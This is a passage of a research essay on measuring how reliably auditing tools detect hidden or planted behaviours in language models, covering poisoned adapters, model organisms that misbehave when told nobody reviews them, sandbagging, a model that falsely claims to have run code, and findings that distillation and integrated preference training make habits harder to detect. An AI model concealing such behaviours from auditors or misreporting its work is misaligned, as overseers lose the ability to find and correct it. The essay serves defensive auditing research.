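In Sun and colleagues' experiments, one way of making stage B more sensitive added no false alarms, but another added many. Letting models write longer responses raised detections from 64 to 69 of 108, with no false alarms in 70 clean evaluations at either length. Running stage B on all 141 tasks instead of three raised the number of poisoned models flagged from 56 to 106 of 108, but it also raised the number of clean models flagged from 1 to 21 of 30. The method then named the right task for only 16 poisoned models, down from 55.

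Their white-box comparison had a subtler problem. When they measured how far a model's internal states had moved beyond the average shift in clean fine-tuned models, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for all 108 models, compared with 73 in Stage A. They then tried one such measure on three clean models, each trained on one of the three target tasks with normal answers, and each model's training task ranked first. The measure had amplified the trace of training on the task, which is present with or without poison.

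### Training a small part of the model

Limited-parameter fine-tuning amplifies a suspected behaviour by training the model to show it. The auditor prepares a few hundred blatant examples and fine-tunes on them, but updates only a random fraction *p* of the trainable weights, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less training to show it everywhere. The auditor compares the resulting judge score with the score after training all the weights:

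recovered elicitability = score with fraction *p* ÷ score with all weights.

A value near 1 means that training a small part of the model brought out almost as much of the behaviour as full training did. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but does not need to know the trigger.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* starts with five model organisms, each with 8 billion parameters. Each misbehaves in its own way, such as failing to warn about obvious dangers, when its instructions say that nobody reviews its responses. Each has a control trained on the same user messages with good answers. Ten prompting attacks did not separate the organisms from the controls. After the experimenters trained 5% of the weights, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control. If the organisms and controls did not differ, all five comparisons would come out this way by chance one time in 32.

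The experimenters then tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, using 200 examples of a related behaviour instead of the planted one. For the model opposed to AI regulation, the examples dismissed a company's internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. All seven models could be distinguished from the unmodified Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights were trained.

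The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. With 5% of the weights trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model.

These experiments vary *p*, the strength of the amplifier, but not the strength of the planted signal. They also use seven AuditBench models chosen because each showed its behaviour clearly when triggered. The results therefore give no detection limit, and amplification might not work on a behaviour that appears in 5% of triggered responses.

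Amplification raises the score of blanks too, because the training examples teach the behaviour to any model. If too few weights are trained, neither the organisms nor the blanks learn anything, and if all of them are trained, the blanks catch up with the organisms, so the slope *S* disappears at both extremes. The useful range lies between them and differs by behaviour. For most of the five organisms, the gap in scores was widest when 3% to 10% of the weights were trained, but for one that leaves long tasks unfinished, it was widest at 10% to 50%.

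The experimenters also found it hard to teach that last organism its own behaviour when they compared different behaviours on the same model. A low score can therefore mean that the behaviour is hard to teach by changing only a few weights, rather than that the model lacks it. This weakens comparisons such as the one between false claims about code and angry outbursts, unless the two are equally hard to teach to a clean model.

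The untouched Qwen3-14B is also a weaker blank than the five controls, because the controls were fine-tuned on the same user messages as the organisms, though on half as many examples. The five training seeds in the AuditBench comparison provide only repeat measurements of the same models, and the paper states that it does not establish false-positive or false-negative rates.

To turn this into a graded test, an experimenter could train models to show one behaviour in roughly 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of triggered responses, with several training seeds at each level, and fine-tune a set of clean models on the same tasks. Amplifying all the models with the same value of *p*, fixed in advance, would show how detection changes with the behaviour's frequency, and the clean models would provide a baseline. Repeating the test at other values of *p* would show whether weak behaviours need stronger amplification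 than blatant ones.

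## Why a measured limit does not carry over to other models

The same concentration of a drug can give different readings in water and in blood. Proteins in blood may bind part of the drug and keep the instrument from detecting it, and other molecules may strengthen or weaken the signal. Chemists call this the matrix effect. They can correct for it by calibrating the instrument in the material they will test. They can also add a known amount of the drug to the sample and check how much of it the instrument detects.

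For an AI model, the matrix is the base model together with the training that installed the behaviour. Lelle's weight statistic detected every poisoned adapter on a small model but barely worked on a larger model from the same family. However, the adapters' attack success rates were not matched across the two models. A stricter test compares models that show the same habit equally often. If the habit is equally easy to detect in each of them, a limit stated as an expression rate should hold for all of them.

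### Equal expression, unequal readings

Szablewski and colleagues ran this test in July 2026. They planted their three habits (the taste for Italian food, the fixation on submarines and the false facts about cakes) in two base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. For each habit they used seven training methods:

- Two methods train on example conversations, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.
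- Two train on documents that express the habit indirectly, such as news articles and advertisements, again with and without mixing.
- Two use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred answer shows the habit.
- The last, integrated DPO, repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with the habit written into less than 2.5% of about 378,000 preference pairs. This imitates a habit that a model picks up during ordinary training.

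The full set has 61 models. To equalize expressed strength, the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data for each method. On 435 test prompts that contained the trigger, most versions of a habit had a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. For the OLMo models in the main comparison, the rates were 9% to 15% for Italian food, 23% to 31% for the cake facts and 75% to 81% for submarines.

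A match to within six points is loose for the weakest habit. The untrained OLMo already favours Italian food in 3% of its answers, so two versions at 9.2% and 14.5% add about 6 and 11.5 points, which makes the second habit nearly twice as strong as the first. The match is much closer for submarines.

The team then applied four white-box tools, all of which compared the trained model's activations with those of a reference model without the habit.

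- Activation oracles described the differences in words, using 20 prompts unrelated to the habit. An AI investigator that did not know the habit made repeated guesses from these descriptions, and the score is the share of guesses that judges accepted.
- Steering added the average difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. An investigator compared the steered and normal answers, and a judge graded its guess from 1 to 5.
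- The logit lens translated the differences into words. A judge who knew the habit picked out the relevant ones, and the score is the total probability that the lens assigned to them.
- The Jacobian lens works in the same way but corrects for the way a model's representations change from layer to layer.

To estimate how well a tool could score by chance, the team had judges look for one habit in models trained to have another. With these models as blanks, the bound on chance success for activation oracles was at most 6.4%.

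The table gives the logit-lens scores for the OLMo submarine models. The team excluded the two document-trained versions because an investigator could often guess the habit from those models' ordinary answers.

| Training method | Expression rate | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Separate DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Separate DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
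| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is about 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest score. Differences in how strongly the models express the signal therefore can't explain the gap.

Currie's formula shows how much such a gap could change a detection limit. The untrained OLMo mentions submarines in 21% of these answers, so training raised the rate by 54 to 60 points in all five models. Suppose the score rises linearly from zero as the rate increases, and blanks are equally noisy for every training method. The limit, 3.29σ ÷ *S*, is then inversely proportional to the score gained per point. If the lens could detect a rise of 2 points in a model trained on unmixed conversations, it would need a rise of about 44 points in one trained with integrated DPO. Nobody has checked whether the relationship is linear, so these numbers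 are only an illustration.

Scores from the other tools also varied widely between versions of the same habit, but they did not rank the training methods consistently. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest score with activation oracles and steering in almost every comparison. Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma left the ranking of methods much the same for Italian food but changed it substantially for the cake facts. The submarine habit was generally harder to recover from a second set of models trained on newly generated examples than from models trained on rewritten examples from existing datasets, even though expression rates were similar.

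Random differences between training runs seem too small to account for all this, since shuffling the training data changed the scores very little. But the team had the resources to repeat the training only for the cake facts. The tools scored poorly on those facts in most versions, so the scores had little room to vary widely.

### Students that are harder to read

The largest drop in detectability came from distillation, in which a clean model (the student) trains on answers written by another model (the teacher). Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students. Most learned from one of the planted models, and the rest from a clean model instructed to show the habit. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, because a teacher can pass traits to a student with the same base through seemingly unrelated data.

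The team tuned the students to show the habit about as often as their teachers did, but activation oracles averaged 16.3% accuracy on students of the planted models, compared with 41.1% on the planted models themselves. Accuracy also depended on how the teacher was trained, falling from 28.9% for students of conversation-trained teachers to 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers and 5.6% for students of DPO-trained teachers.

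Szablewski and colleagues suggest that, in planted models, the tools partly detect the unnatural style of the training examples. A student learns the habit only from text in its teacher's ordinary style, so it would not pick up the unnatural style. The researchers did not test this explanation.

These percentages average many guesses about each model, so they are not the probability that an auditor would flag a newly trained one. The study also cannot provide a detection limit, because it tests each habit at only one expression rate. The habits with higher rates were easier to detect, but this may be because submarines are a more conspicuous topic than Italian food, whatever the rate. To plot detection against expression rate, an experimenter would have to train each habit at several matched rates, which the team recommends as a next step. The models are also very small and the habits harmless,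 and nobody knows whether the gaps would widen or shrink for a large model with a deceptive objective.

### Two experiments on dilution

These results seem to contradict one earlier finding. In October 2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reported that mixing ordinary text in with the training documents mostly removed the traces of planted false facts. Adding just one unrelated text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably.

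Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always making cake-related text more likely. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. The three fine-tuned models then predicted the training documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better. When unrelated text is mixed into the training data, a constant bias towards cakes improves predictions less.

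Szablewski and colleagues diluted their data one to one and found no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, dilution substantially lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Minder and colleagues | Szablewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | False facts, taught through documents | False facts and two habits, taught by three methods |
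| Training examples with the signal | Fixed at 40,000 | Adjusted for each model |
| Expressed strength after mixing | Fell, severely in one model | Kept roughly constant |
| Unrelated data | Web text | Web text for documents, chat data otherwise |
| Main tools | Translation into words, steering | The same kinds of tool, plus activation oracles |

The treatment of expressed strength is an obvious possible reason for the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because in the earlier experiment the traces also faded in the two models that lost much less of their belief in the false facts.

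The later experiment's comparisons between mixed and unmixed models do not isolate the effect of unrelated data, because the team had to change other things along with the mixture to keep the expression rate constant. For the cake facts, the unmixed DPO model on OLMo trained on 2,688 pairs that carried the signal, and the mixed one on about 6,750. For Italian food, the unmixed DPO model trained on 2,560 such pairs, and the mixed one on about 128 at ten times the learning rate.

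The difference in tools may also matter. The logit lens is more like the earlier study's tools than activation oracles are, and in the later study mixed models scored somewhat lower on it where its readings were clearly above chance. The later study's document-trained OLMo models were also trained on at most 1,440 texts, so they may never have overfitted as the models trained on 40,000 documents did. A direct test would dilute the 40,000 documents with unrelated data, restore the original strength of belief by a fixed procedure, and apply both sets of tools. Until someone does this, experimenters can't use the share of unrelated data as a scale of difficulty.

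### How training methods shape a benchmark score

AuditBench plants its behaviours in only two ways, through documents and through example conversations, and some tools do far better on one than on the other. One such tool is perplexity differencing, a 2026 method. The auditor has the suspect model continue about 10,000 three-token openings taken from ordinary text. The auditor then ranks the continuations by how much harder they are to predict for a reference model than for the suspect model, and reads the top-ranked ones.

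Its developers tried this on 76 published model organisms, and for most of them the top of the list revealed the planted behaviour. Some backdoored models produced their hidden output without the trigger. In AuditBench, an investigator with these lists succeeded in 73% of cases on average and was nearly perfect on the document-trained models. Those models make up half of the benchmark, so the investigator's success rate on the conversation-trained half must have been only about 50%. The method also found no sign of sandbagging in the models from Taylor and colleagues' auditing games, perhaps because sandbagging is not tied to any particular text that the method could reveal.

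*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar split for a white-box tool. The tool subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, breaks each resulting table of differences into simple patterns, and keeps only the largest, on the theory that a planted behaviour is concentrated there. It substantially outperformed earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones.

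A benchmark's average depends on its mix of training methods. Suppose a tool succeeds on 95% of document-trained models and 35% of conversation-trained ones. It scores 65% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, 80% if three quarters are document-trained, and 50% if one quarter are. Neither of AuditBench's training methods resembles integrated DPO, so a high AuditBench score provides little evidence that a tool can detect habits a model acquires during ordinary preference training.

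### More training methods and less damaged models

The most direct remedy is to plant each habit by several methods and measure a limit for each. Seven methods at four strengths, with ten training seeds each, would require 280 models for one habit in one base model, not counting blanks. Integrated DPO is the most demanding method, because it repeats a whole stage of training and requires the developer's original data. Distillation is a less demanding way to get difficult test cases. Activation oracles were 6.0% accurate on students of separately trained DPO teachers, compared with 10.8% on integrated DPO models.

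Another remedy is to check that planting the habit has not damaged the model in other ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than their base models, and that some repeat training data unprompted. An auditor may notice this damage, or it may distort the signal that a tool would otherwise read.

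Wang and colleagues propose comparing the organism with its base model on tests of general knowledge and chat quality. They also ask a language model to tell the two apart by their reasoning on school mathematics problems, where accuracy near 50% is ideal. Finally, they measure how many of the words read from the activation differences relate to the planted behaviour.

On 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models, the results of these checks varied with the training method. Surprisingly, the logit lens worked better on less damaged models, and its performance correlated with both general knowledge (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). Some of the differences between training methods may therefore reflect damage to the models. Wang and colleagues used DPO to retrain 80 models from another published collection, whose models follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. The logit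 lens tended to improve more on models that regained more of their general ability. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that the damage itself hid the rule or habit.

Wang and colleagues also trained their own models to have demographic biases in medical decisions, such as tending to choose low doses for Asian patients. For these models, they advise against the dilution that Minder and colleagues recommend. Adding chat data made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's in all six comparisons, partly because the models learned from the chat data to use bulleted lists often. The undiluted models also had almost no readable trace in their activations, so dilution had little to remove.

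Their preferred remedy is to merge the trained model with its base. If *W*₀ stands for the base model's weights and *W*₁ for the trained model's, the merged weights are

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁,

with *q* between 0 and 1. In one model with an age bias, the bias appeared about as often at *q* = 0.8 as at full strength, but fell below the team's minimum at 0.6 and lower. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as *q* fell.

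Merging might also help with graded tests, because it can produce several strengths of a habit from one training run, though experimenters would still need several runs as replicates. Lowering *q* also shrinks every other change that training made, including any that cause false positives, so the blanks would need the same merging.

Even when models pass the checks, a limit measured on them may not apply to other models. In audits of 163 of the medical models, how a model's quality related to the visibility of its bias depended on the bias. Under the Jacobian lens, the race bias was more visible in models with better medical accuracy, while the gender bias was less visible in models with better chat quality. Such scores therefore can't be used to convert a limit from one kind of model to another. Wang and colleagues add that the checks are only proxies for realism, and experimenters who optimize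 for them may satisfy them without making the models realistic.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Tests on behaviour that nobody planted avoid the problem of artificial training, but they need another source of known answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, get these answers by experiment. Their system samples a model's answers to real users' prompts, picks out an unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the names had been causing the error.

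The team used such experiments to test activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes activations in free text. An AI predictor read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less. None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two target models, and this held for predictors from three AI developers.

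Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with audits of planted behaviours, where the same kinds of tool have helped. Narrow fine-tuning often makes a concept appear in the activations even when the prompt gives no reason for it, and an auditor can look for such concepts. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools' output tended to mention both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The free-text tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

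The two tasks differ. An auditor of a planted model tries to name an unknown habit, while the predictor already knew the behaviour and had to judge its cause. The rules also barred steering and other tools that intervene in the model, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore does not give a detection limit for natural behaviour, but it is a reason to doubt that success on planted habits carries over.

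Each investigation costs only one or two dollars, so such tests could become routine, but they can't cover everything an auditor cares about. The system only finds behaviours that show up in sampled answers and that an edit to the prompt can switch on or off. An objective that appears once in a million conversations would probably never appear in the sample.

### What a limit on planted models can claim

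The best argument for continuing to plant signals is that measuring how often a tool misses a well-hidden behaviour requires models known to contain one. Planting remains the main way to get such models.

A laboratory that reports a detection limit for an auditing tool should say which models it applies to, just as a chemist says which material a limit applies to. For example, it might report that its tool flags at least 95% of OLMo 2 models trained on example conversations to favour Italian food, provided that they show the habit in at least 12% of relevant answers, and that it flags at most 5% of clean models trained in the same way. If the laboratory has tested several training methods, it should report the limit for each and highlight the highest. If it had tested seven, an eighth method drawn at random from the same pool would have a one-in-eight chance of having a higher limit than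 all seven. Even this modest assurance does not extend to a commercial developer's training, because that is not a random draw from the pool.

An auditor who has the suspect model's weights could use the chemists' other remedy by fine-tuning a copy to carry a known habit at a known strength, then checking whether the tool finds it. If the tool misses the habit, the auditor has good reason not to trust a clean result for that model. Finding it would be weaker evidence that a clean result can be trusted, because the added habit comes from narrow fine-tuning and the hidden one may not.

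The results on integrated DPO and distillation suggest that natural behaviours are harder to find than planted ones, which would make a limit measured on planted models a best case. But the logit lens did worse on models that training had damaged, and a commercial model is unlikely to have that kind of damage, so for some tools the limit could be too pessimistic.
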